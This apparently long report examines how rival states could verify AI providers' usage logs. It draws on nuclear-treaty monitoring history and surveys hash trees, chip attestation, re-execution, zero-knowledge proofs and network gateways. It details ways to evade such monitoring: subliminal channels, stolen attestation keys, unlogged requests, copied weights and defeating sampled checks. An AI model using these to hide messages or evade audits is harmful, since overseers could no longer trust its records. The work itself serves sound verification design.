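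A second approach would leave the readings unencrypted and add a short authentication code, which the instrument would calculate from the reading and a secret key. American analysts with the same key would repeat the calculation, and an altered reading would no longer match its code. *Authentication Without Secrets* (Pierson and Robertson, 2015) explains that Simmons's phrase "authentication without secrecy" came to mean this arrangement, in which anyone can read the message but the key stays secret.

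This left far less room for espionage, because only the code was unreadable. But the Soviets still couldn't check the code, because the key needed to check it could also be used to produce one. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, saw no solution. If the host got the key in advance, it could forge readings, and if it got the key afterwards, it had to trust the monitor in the meantime.

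### One key to sign and another to check

Public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, lets the instrument sign data with a secret key and everyone else check its signatures with a public one. Knowing the public key doesn't help anyone sign.

The method Adleman and Rivest described can be shown with very small numbers. Suppose the reading is 5 and the secret key is 7. The instrument multiplies seven 5s together, divides the result by 33 and sends the remainder, which is 14. The Soviets know the number 33 and the public key, 3. They multiply three 14s together, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 5, so they can see what the Americans will see. To forge a reading of 6, they would need the secret key. They could easily work out the key from numbers this small, but not from numbers hundreds of digits long.

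A forger could still send a random number. If the Soviets sent 15, the Americans would calculate a reading of 9, which nobody had measured. The remedy is to require a pattern that random numbers rarely produce. In Simmons's example, each genuine message is a reading of 48 binary digits followed by 16 zeros. A random forgery would produce a result ending in 16 zeros only about once in 65,536 attempts.

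Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes a seismometer containing a tamper-proof module that signs each block of data and sends it to both governments, and perhaps to the United Nations. Both governments can read and check all the data, and the host can't forge a block.

The monitoring country might still be able to forge the data, because it made the secret key. If the Americans announced that a seismometer had caught the Soviets testing a bomb, the Soviets could reply that the Americans had signed the evidence themselves. Simmons's 1988 paper *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* proposed linking two or more authentication channels, each contributed by a different party. A forgery would then need every party's cooperation, so a neutral state could believe the record without trusting either rival.

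State B would need something similar to persuade others that A had attacked its power grid, because a log that only B could have signed would convince hardly anyone but B. Simmons considered his solution complete only for the problem of data manipulation. He assumed that the rest of the system worked and that the instrument was measuring what it was supposed to.

### A message hidden in a valid signature

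By then Simmons had also found that a signature could itself carry secret messages. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery to 1978, when the United States was considering a way to let the Soviets count its Minuteman missiles without learning which of 1,000 silos held them.

ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) recounts a plan for checking that the Americans kept to an agreed limit of 100 missiles. Trucks would keep moving between the silos, some with missiles and some with dummies, so that the Soviets never knew where to aim. A sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", and more than 100 "missile" reports would show that the Americans had broken the agreement. A Soviet-built module would authenticate each report. Simmons realised that this module could also reveal which silo it was in.

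Simmons's simplest version uses two secret keys that match the same public key. The Americans calculate the same innocent answer whichever key the module signs with. But the Soviets can tell which key produced the signature, and they have agreed that the first means 0 and the second means 1, so each answer carries one hidden digit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

Other signature methods leave more room. The ElGamal method uses a new random number for every signature, and the parts of the signature satisfy

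m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

Here *m* is the message, *u* is the secret key, *r* is the random number, and *x* and *y* are the two halves of the signature. The last part of the equation means that both sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p* − 1, where *p* is a public prime number. Someone who knows only the public key can confirm that the signature is valid but can't find *r*. An accomplice who also knows *u* can solve the equation for *r*. So if the module uses a secret message as *r*, the accomplice can read it, while the signature looks normal to everyone else.

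The accomplice can receive a short message without the secret key. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, points out that the module can keep trying random numbers until the signature ends in the digits of the message. Sending ten binary digits this way takes about a thousand attempts, which is trivial for a computer, and ten digits are enough to number 1,024 silos.

It is less certain how much the flaw mattered at the time, though doubts about the history don't affect the mathematics. ScienceBlogs reports that the US National Security Agency accepted that the flaw existed in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent in practice. According to Simmons, the plan to shuffle missiles was dropped because of its cost. A reader of the blog also doubted that Simmons had remembered the treaty and the type of missile correctly.

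Under an AI agreement, A might refuse any signing device built by B, because the device could sign accurate records in A's data centre while slowly leaking a key or a customer's name. B would have the same objection to a device built by A. They would have to design one together, or pass the device's traffic through equipment that removes hidden messages.

### How the test-ban network shares its data

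The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests led to a worldwide version of what Simmons had planned for two countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna collects data from more than 300 facilities that detect vibrations in the ground, sounds in the sea and air, and radioactive particles or gas. The 1996 Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations.

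The CTBTO's *International Data Centre* page says the network uses digital signatures and satellite timestamps to show that data are authentic, and that the data should arrive within seconds of being sent. Every state that has signed the treaty may see all the raw data and the organisation's analysis. Each government, not the CTBTO, judges whether somebody has tested a bomb, and because it can examine the evidence itself, it doesn't have to trust the analysts in Vienna.

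The host countries run the stations, unlike in Simmons's plan, and some of their staff also handle the keys. A CTBTO course in April 2026, *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, was to teach station operators to generate pairs of keys and install the certificates that authenticate them. Signatures made this way protect well against tampering between the station and Vienna, but probably less well against a government that controls the station.

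Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how one organisation dealt with this. They don't name the organisation, but the description fits the CTBTO. Several people had to approve the certificate for each station's key, and nobody could work alone on a critical part of the system. Instruments signed the data as close to the sensor as possible. Where an underground or underwater sensor was too simple to make a standard certificate request, observers on site collected its public key in person. The system also compared data from different kinds of sensor, so that one corrupted station would be unlikely to mislead everyone.

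At least six contractors around the world helped specify the authentication system, and governments' worries about exporting encryption ruled out some methods the designers had considered. An AI agreement would probably involve similar bargaining over which country's cryptography to use.

### Five silent stations in August 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a missile test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five people. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California concluded that Russia had been testing a missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. Two days after the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, the two nearest Russian stations that sample the air for radioactive particles, stopped sending data to Vienna.

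*Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that by 13 August only two of Russia's seven particle stations were still transmitting. Russian officials told the CTBTO that there were "communication and network issues". According to The Fiji Times, a CTBTO simulation showed the cloud from the explosion reaching Dubna and Kirov on 10 and 11 August, just as the stations there stopped transmitting.

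Bushuev and Lasica (2019) found in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* that Russia's Defence Ministry ran the stations. Experts they interviewed believed Russia had deliberately cut off the data. One of them, Anne Pellegrino, thought the stations had probably kept recording without sending the results.

Pollack (2019) reports in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* that the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within a few days of one another. Coincidence is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation doesn't rule out a shared cause, such as a fault in a network that all five used. The outages' match with the path of the cloud is stronger evidence of a deliberate shutdown, although two of the five stations were far to the east.

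If Russia did want to hide something, the signatures would have made it hard to send false readings, but they could not prevent it from withholding data. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover the development of weapons. His argument had some merit, because the treaty has never entered into force and nobody accused Russia of testing a bomb. Two of the stations had resumed sending data by 20 August.

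The Russian monitoring stations' silence after the rocket explosion hid rather little. The Barents Observer's *Russia’s Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* reports that four of the network's stations had detected an event that coincided with the explosion. Russia's own weather service later published a list of radioactive substances found in a nearby city, which confirmed that nuclear fission had occurred. Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute said in Dawn's *Global network’s nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data. He also thought the silence itself was informative, because monitoring can make guilty parties act guilty.

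B could learn something from a gap in the log in the same way, if A had promised to deliver it without interruption. An agreement should therefore require delivery and set a deadline for explaining any gap. Some gaps will have innocent causes. The CTBTO, for example, has traced some of its own failures to rodents that ate through cables.

### Recordings that Iran kept

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, used its own cameras to monitor sites in Iran, but Iran kept the recordings. Under its 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran let the agency install cameras in places such as workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped the extra monitoring it had accepted under the deal.

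Two days before the change took effect, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the cameras could run for up to three more months. Iran would store the recordings, and the inspectors would not see them. If the United States lifted its sanctions in that time, Iran would hand over the recordings; otherwise it would delete them. The two sides extended this arrangement by a month, to 24 June, and then let it lapse. In September they agreed that inspectors could service the cameras and change the memory cards, which would stay in Iran under both parties' seals.

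The recordings already had a gap by then. In June, saboteurs had attacked a centrifuge workshop at Karaj, and Iran removed the four cameras there. One had been destroyed, and inspectors found that its storage unit was missing from the remains. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras to plan the attack, much as Soviet officials might have suspected an American seismometer, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, rejected the idea. The IAEA installed new cameras at the end of the year, but Iran kept their recordings too.

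In June 2022 the IAEA's board criticised Iran for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by taking down 27 cameras. Inspections under its older safeguards agreement continued, but monitoring of centrifuge production stopped.

Inspectors lost what they call "continuity of knowledge". If they have counted the centrifuges once and watched every new one since, they know how many there are and where they went. After a break in monitoring, they can count the machines they are shown, but they can't tell whether Iran made others and moved them elsewhere. The IAEA warned in 2022 that it would have difficulty establishing a new baseline even with all the recordings. It later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges, their main parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and could not restore it.

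Joint seals could show whether anyone had opened the memory cards, but they gave the IAEA no way to obtain the cards, so Iran could use the recordings to bargain for an end to sanctions. A could likewise bargain with its own logs if it stored them under a joint seal. Even an early fingerprint of the logs would be of little use to B unless A eventually released them.

### Where the comparison with AI logs fails

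| | Test-ban station | IAEA camera in Iran | AI usage log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to record | States, through the CTBTO | The IAEA, by agreement with Iran | The provider |
| What it records | Vibrations, sounds and radioactivity | Work at a nuclear site | What customers typed and what the model answered |
| Who can read it | Every signatory | The IAEA, if Iran releases it | The provider, and often its home state |
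| Does missing data leave a gap? | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Other evidence | Stations in other countries | Inspections, in part | Mostly traces on victims' computers |

The most important difference between seismic data and AI usage logs is the instrument that records them. A seismometer belongs to a monitoring system that states designed to catch violations, and it measures ground motion, which no government can dictate. A usage log is written by the provider's own software. If that software replaced a customer's real prompt with a harmless one before the log was signed, the signature would still be valid.

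A seismometer produces data continuously, even when nothing happens, so a missing hour is obvious. A usage log gains an entry only when somebody sends a request, so requests sent with logging switched off leave no gap. Numbering the entries would expose later deletions but not these requests, because they would never have received a number.

Seismometers in other countries can detect a large explosion in Russia, so Moscow can't suppress all the records of it. But an AI prompt sent from an office in state A to a data centre in state A may leave no trace anywhere else until someone uses the answer.

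Simmons could let both governments read all the data because tremors aren't secret, and the host could compare the readings with those from its own seismometer nearby. AI usage logs are private, so B, as the monitor, would have to check records that it mostly couldn't read. A would also have trouble spotting a hidden message in text it had approved for release, since nobody can predict what a customer will type or how a model will answer.

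The nearest equivalent of a seismometer in a data centre would be an instrument that both states had inspected, attached to the network cable. It would record the traffic whether or not the provider's software logged it, although A could still unplug the instrument.

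## Cryptographic proof that a log is genuine

Simmons's signatures show that a record came from whoever holds the key, but the provider holds the key to its own log, so B would want further checks. Hash commitments can show that nobody has changed the March record since a certain time, and attestation can show which software wrote it. Re-execution tests whether the stated model gives the recorded output, and a zero-knowledge proof can do the same without revealing secrets such as the model's weights. Together, mathematics and hardware can probably replace much of the trust in the company, at least for the records it has, but they can't supply a record of a request that was never logged.

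### Fingerprints for a billion records

A hash function turns data of any length into a fingerprint of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same fingerprint. If someone changes the safety score in the sample record from 0.71 to 0.07, the fingerprint changes completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same fingerprint.

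The simplest way to protect a log with hashes is a hash chain. The software hashes each new record's fingerprint together with the previous result, so the latest result depends on every record so far. But checking an early record means repeating every later step, so with a billion records, B might need 32 gigabytes of fingerprints to check one.

With a Merkle tree, the provider can prove that a record is in the log by disclosing only that record and a few fingerprints. Suppose the log has eight records. The software hashes each record to produce a fingerprint, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, which leaves four, then two, then a single fingerprint called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the provider gives B the record and the fingerprints of record 4, of records 1 and 2 together, and of records 5 to 8 together. B hashes record 3, then hashes the result with each of those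 fingerprints in turn. If B ends up with the root it already holds, record 3 was in the log when the provider calculated that root.

Doubling the size of the log adds only one fingerprint to the proof. A tree of a billion records needs 30 levels, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The proof therefore consists of 30 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. The provider can also use a few dozen fingerprints to prove that April's tree still contains all of March's records unchanged.

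The fingerprints don't reveal other customers' prompts if the software adds a secret random number to each record before hashing it. Without that number, B could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and compare the result with the fingerprint. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a design for checking commercial AI services, takes the same precaution when committing to a model's calculations.

A tree is less useful for showing that something is absent. If the provider has sorted the records by account number, it can show that customer 4471 has no records because accounts 4470 and 4472 are adjacent. B would still need evidence that the whole tree was sorted correctly, and sorting by account doesn't help with a search for a particular make of relay.

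### Why the root has to leave early

A provider that keeps the root to itself can edit a record, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. An ordinary server could do this for a billion records within hours. The root is useful to B only once B, or a custodian outside A's control, has a copy. In 1995 the American company Surety began printing fingerprints of its customers' documents in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*, so that backdating a document would have required altering old newspapers in libraries.

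If the provider sends B a new root every minute, anyone has less than a minute to edit the sample record without leaving a trace. A root is 32 bytes long however many requests it covers, so frequent deliveries don't show how busy the provider is. B should also compare its roots with those that other parties receive, because a provider could keep one tree for B and another for everybody else.

Hashing logs is the cheapest and most mature of the tools. The United Nations brief suggests starting with cryptographic audit trails or self-reporting, because sophisticated checks built into chips would take some years to develop and install. But a company can only hash what it records. On Amazon's Bedrock, which offers many developers' models, logging of requests is off by default, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. An early root hash also preserves any false entries in the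 log.

### Attested software on protected chips

Attestation is meant to guard against dishonest software. A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts this part's memory with keys that the operating system never has. When a program starts there, the hardware measures it and signs the measurement, and anyone can trace the signature to a manufacturer's key.

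A and B could use this to agree on a logging program. B's engineers would read the source code and record the finished program's fingerprint. Before handling any prompts, the provider's machines would have to attest that they had loaded this program. If someone at the provider added a routine that replaced certain prompts with harmless ones, the fingerprint would no longer match. B would still depend on its engineers having found any flaw that could let someone tamper with the program as it ran.

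Nvidia offers a confidential mode that extends the protection to its AI chips. The hardware encrypts the links between the main processor and the AI chips, and between the AI chips, and each AI chip supplies its own attestation report. Prompts, outputs and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) therefore stay hidden from the machine's operators. Song points out that this approach does not cover the AI chips that Google and Amazon design, so a provider that uses those would need a different one.

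### Attacks by people with physical access

In autumn 2025, three research projects showed that people who can open a server and attach cheap equipment to its memory can defeat these protections. A team led from KU Leuven in Belgium carried out Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University in the United States carried out WireTap and TEE.fail. In the table, SGX and TDX are Intel's names for its trusted execution environments, and SEV-SNP is AMD's.

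| Project | Products affected | Cost of equipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to protected data on Intel machines; false attestation on AMD machines |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Theft of attestation keys, which also undermined Nvidia's confidential mode |

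A stolen key is the worst result for B, because A could run any logging program on an unprotected machine and use the key to sign a statement that the agreed program was running on a protected one.

Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan a fix for TEE.fail. Nvidia had already taken the same position in its white paper on the H100 chip, which, as noze notes, lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. Researchers often exclude such attacks too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's system, excludes attackers who open the chip's casing to probe the connections inside. *PAL\*M* (2026), which proposes attestations about the properties of large models, excludes the swapping of AI chips and attacks on the memory connection.

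This limit is sensible for most customers. A hospital that rents a server mainly fears hackers and other tenants, and has little reason to expect the data centre's owner to take the machine apart. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which cites WireTap, proposes a way to show that a protected machine is running in a known cloud company's data centre. This would reassure the hospital, but B already knows that the machine is in A's data centre and is worried mainly for that reason.

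### A's building and a rival's chip

A's engineers could work on a server for months, using far better equipment than a university can afford, and inspectors would not see this unless the agreement let them watch the machines. Even before these attacks, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubted in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing AI chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants states to halt or limit AI development.

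B must also trust the company that designed the chip, since attestation depends on the manufacturer's keys. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American. If A is the United States and B is China, Beijing would be relying on one American company's chip to authenticate another's log. The US government tried to make Apple sign software against its will in the San Bernardino case, and it could try the same with a chipmaker.

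If A is China and its provider uses American chips, Washington would have more confidence in the keys, but Chinese engineers would have physical control of the machines. China would also have reasons to object to American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. If the provider switched to Huawei chips, a Chinese company would control both the chip's design and its keys, and Washington would face the problem Beijing faced in the earlier case.

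The monitoring could be done by a separate device that both states can inspect. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, save snapshots of the chip's memory and perhaps destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. MIRI's *Summary* of their report adds that such a device would do much less work than an AI chip, so it could be easier to make.

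Experts disagree widely about whether hardware could satisfy rival states. The most optimistic estimate in the United Nations brief is that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic is that it can't be done. The brief also calls for several countries to jointly audit the hardware and software for backdoors, and for a secure supply chain so that nobody can alter a chip on its way to the data centre.

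### Why the same request can give two answers

Re-execution relies less on the provider's hardware. A verifier reruns a recorded request on a trusted machine and compares the result with the output in the log. The comparison is not simple, because a model often gives different answers to the same request.

Providers usually have the software pick each next word at random from the likely ones. These picks are easy to repeat if the log contains the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Rounding is harder to repeat because it depends on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each result. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. AI chips keep more digits, but they add up thousands of numbers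 at a time, and the order can depend on how many other customers' requests they are handling together.

Occasionally such a difference changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the most likely word.

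Their own method avoids this by giving the model the prompt together with the recorded answer, instead of generating the answer again from the beginning. At each position, the checker computes which token the model would have chosen with the same seed, so one early difference doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they didn't, the model usually had only two or three plausible choices. The method also measures how much higher the model scored its own choice than the recorded one. If someone in A changed "open" to "close" in the answer about the breaker, the mismatch would probably be far too large to blame on rounding.

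Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the method could detect a provider that secretly ran a cheaper version of a model, with its numbers compressed to four bits each. With 300 tokens from an honest service and 300 from a cheating one, the scores ranked the two correctly more than 99.9 percent of the time. Subtler changes were harder to detect, such as a small increase in randomness when the honest results came from two types of chip. Some of the results allow false alarms in up to 1 percent of honest tests. If B tested an honest provider daily at that rate, it would get three or four false alarms a year, so it should repeat a failed test before accusing anyone.

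Other methods compare the model's internal values instead of its words. Karvonen and colleagues also developed one of these, and it detected the four-bit compression just as reliably from two tokens. *TOPLOC*, an earlier method, stores 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and made no errors in its own tests of altered models, prompts and precision. Karvonen and colleagues found that it could miss small deviations such as compression. They also argue that methods of this type have a more basic weakness, because the methods show only that a model could have processed a text, not that it wrote the text.

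*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the rounding is mostly predictable. Repeated runs agreed in every bit if the type of chip, the software, the number format, the way the work was divided among chips and the number of requests handled together all stayed the same. Only the number of requests changes constantly during normal service, so the provider would have to log it as one extra number for each step of the calculation. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

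Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, wrote a program that predicts the exact results of several types of Nvidia chip without using those chips. Most of the tests covered separate parts of a small model, but one covered the whole model. Such a program could help Chinese inspectors check a log from chips that US export controls prevent them from buying.

Exact checking might even expose an unlogged request if the provider processed it together with logged ones. The extra request can change how the chip rounds numbers when computing the others, and their results would not match the number of requests in the log. But Cankaya also found that adding a request sometimes changes nothing, particularly when the model is reading a long prompt. A provider that knew when this happened could hide requests in those cases.

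### A data centre that both sides trust

A won't send B its best model and its hospitals' prompts so that B can run them again. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning the work in a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties believe is secure enough not to leak what it processes. They suggest this mainly as a way to check that nobody is secretly training a large model. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done, and the verifier would rerun part of that work in the trusted data centre.

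The same arrangement could test a usage log. The provider would commit to the log by sending B a root. B would then choose records at random, and the provider would deliver them to the trusted facility with proof that they belong to the committed tree. The facility would run them on the stated model and report only how many matched. B must choose after the provider has committed, because otherwise the provider could prepare a clean sample.

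Random checks are good at catching widespread falsification but very poor at catching a single false record. If 1 percent of the records are false and rerunning them would expose this, checking 300 gives B a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If just one record among a billion is false, a million checks would have only a 0.1 percent chance of finding it. B would do better to select records that match its own evidence, such as the make of relay and the date of the attack, though its choices would reveal something about its investigation.

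A careful forger could also pass the test. If the forger replaced the question about the breaker with one about invoices but kept the original answer, running the record again would show that the two don't belong together. But if the forger put the invoice question to the model and stored its answer, the trusted data centre would confirm the record because the model really did give that answer, even though a different exchange took place at 02:16 on 14 March.

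Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". The United Nations brief describes something similar, a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Joint guards would protect against the physical attacks much better than a chip in A's building could, but the two states would still have to agree on whose chips to install.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

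A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. Here, it can show that a model with a certain fingerprint gives a certain output for a certain prompt, and nobody outside the provider needs to see the model.

The provider's software first expresses the model's calculation as a very large set of equations and commits to all the intermediate results, often with a Merkle tree. It then combines the equations so that an error anywhere affects almost everything. In a simplified version with straight lines, two different lines cross at most once, so if the provider claims the wrong line, it will almost certainly differ from the right one at a point the checker picks at random from billions. Real proofs use more complicated curves, and the random points come from a hash of the provider's commitments so that the provider can't choose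 convenient ones.

B could check such a proof on its own computer, with software its own experts had written or examined, so it would not have to trust A's building, the chipmaker or a neutral host. This is the strongest argument for zero-knowledge proofs when two states suspect each other's hardware.

Until recently, cryptographic proofs of a model's output were far too slow. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights would take about 18 days. A year later, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which proves results from a model with 400 billion weights. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described another system and compared it with FlashProve.

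| System | Model and number of weights | Proving speed | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | About 111 tokens per second on one AI chip | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one AI chip | No |
| FlashProve-Next, 2026 | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for a proof based on samples | That is the aim, but part of the security proof is unfinished |

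At FlashProve's speed, proving 2,000 tokens would take one chip about 18 seconds. The older estimate was 18 days, partly because it assumed a separate proof for every token. In a fairer comparison, Solberg found Sable 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per weight and token.

Proving an answer still takes much more computation than producing it. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Solberg puts the cost of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proving a billion such requests would cost about $64 million, but proving one in a thousand of them would cost $64,000, which is trivial for a large provider.

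A method that needs less computation lets the checker inspect a few random paths through the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the whole calculation for a 7-billion-weight model took 5.8 milliseconds. However, each proof includes some of the weights and internal values, which a provider would be reluctant to hand to a rival.

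How much B could conclude from a fast proof depends on how much of the answer the proof covers. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, though by a looser test. FlashProve also accepts a shortened reply as a complete one. The sample record's answer named two commands, so a provider could store only the part with the first command and still have a valid proof. Sable's proofs cover every token, as well as the random choices and the point where the model stopped. But each proof is more than 100 megabytes and leaks some information about the model, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

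Both systems also prove the computations of a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. They replace the usual rounded numbers with whole numbers, so that every step has exactly one correct result. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 agreed with the original on the most likely word in 86.3 percent of positions. A provider would have to serve customers with the whole-number version, or its proofs would not match its log. Solberg's team showed that this is practical. Their whole-number version ran at 79 percent of the speed of a common compressed version when the chip was handling 32 requests together.

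Song would leave the provider's normal software unchanged and prove only a random sample of the calculation, with allowances for rounding. By default, a provider could get almost half of the calculation or almost half of the words wrong in every answer and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers that save money by using a cheaper model, which would affect nearly the whole answer. B, however, has to worry about someone who changes only a few words. Lowering the limit to 10 percent would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and someone could still change the names of two commands and pass.

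These systems mainly serve customers, who know their own prompts. For B, the proof would also have to hide the prompt and link it to its fingerprint in the log. This would probably add little computation, since Solberg proved the hashing of each 64-byte block in about three millionths of a second, not counting one part of the work. In principle, a provider could also prove that no record in the tree mentions a certain make of relay, which would answer B's search without opening the log.

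An invented conversation would pass a zero-knowledge check, as it would pass re-execution, if the model had really processed it. Song states explicitly that such a proof shows whether the provider holds a valid calculation, not which chip did what.

### Requests that leave no entry

The table shows how the tools would deal with four ways of hiding the question about the breaker, if B receives a root every minute and the two sides have agreed on a logging program.

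| What A does | Merkle root | Attested logging program | Re-execution or zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the safety score in June | Exposes it | No help once the record is in ordinary storage | Exposes it only if the check includes the classifier |
| Stores a harmless prompt with the real answer | No help | Prevents it, unless A can forge attestations | Exposes it if B checks that record |
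| Stores a complete harmless exchange | No help | Prevents it, unless A can forge attestations | No help |
| Uses a copy of the model on other machines | No help | No help | No help |

The last row shows a limit that all these methods share. A's intelligence service could copy the model's weights to a few of its own servers and run its query there. The provider would still believe its log was complete. Every root would match, every attestation could be genuine, and the trusted data centre would confirm every sample.

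Certificate Transparency, a system that protects web browsing, shows what is needed to expose omissions from a log. Websites use certificates to prove their identity, and the companies that issue the certificates record them in public logs built on Merkle trees. Some major browsers reject certificates that come without evidence of logging, so a forger gains little by keeping a false one out of the logs. A substation has no comparable protection against malicious code, which works just as well if the AI request that produced it was never logged.

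*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI models. Fifteen already use commercial technology, but it rated none as adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) likewise treats re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs as checks that need separate measures, such as network taps, against undeclared computation.

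Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so tightly that they can't leave a data centre, and then watching that data centre closely. This would work best against thieves and disloyal employees. But if A's government wanted a copy, the people guarding the weights might hand it over.

They also propose counting chip-hours. A data centre with 100 AI chips has 74,400 chip-hours in March, and if checked records account for 70,000 of them, B can ask what the chips were doing for the other 4,400. This could rule out a large training run, which takes millions of chip-hours, but not the question about the breaker, which the model would have answered in a few seconds.

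## Checking a log against data-centre traffic

Cryptographic checks start from whatever record the provider has written. B would depend less on the provider if B recorded the traffic itself, at the cables where requests enter A's data centre and answers leave it. B would then treat the provider's log only as a declaration to test against that traffic.

Checking a log against data-centre traffic would expose a forgery that re-execution misses, in which the provider logs a harmless exchange that the model really produced. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), a study of how to catch people smuggling out a model's weights in its answers, describes the same weakness in re-execution. A network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable, would record what actually left the building.

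### A gateway between the internet and the AI chips

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) gives a detailed design for such a tap. A gateway would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world, fingerprint the traffic for B, and remove hidden messages from it. Neither state would have to trust a chip made by the other. We can follow customer 4471's request through the gateway, assuming that the provider runs its own data centre.

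The request arrives encrypted, and a machine at the edge of the data centre decrypts it. The gateway sits just behind that machine, before the traffic spreads out to the AI servers, so both the prompt and the answer pass through it in readable form. If the data centre also encrypts its internal traffic, the gateway fingerprints the encrypted version, and the provider has to keep the keys needed to decrypt that traffic in a later check.

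The gateway then cleans the headers. Data travels in packets, and each packet has a header with addresses and sequence numbers. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so they can carry secret messages. At 1,000 requests a second, a customer who connects from port 5000 to mean 0 and from port 5001 to mean 1 could send about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway overwrites these fields and stores the original values so that replies still reach the right program. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could carry a message too.

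The replacement values have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack connections. But if either side chose them alone, it could hide messages in them. Each side's device therefore picks a number and commits to it by sending a fingerprint of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. If A's number is 0110 and B's is 1010, the gateway writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and gets 1100. Neither side can steer the result, because neither can change its number after seeing the other's. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait.

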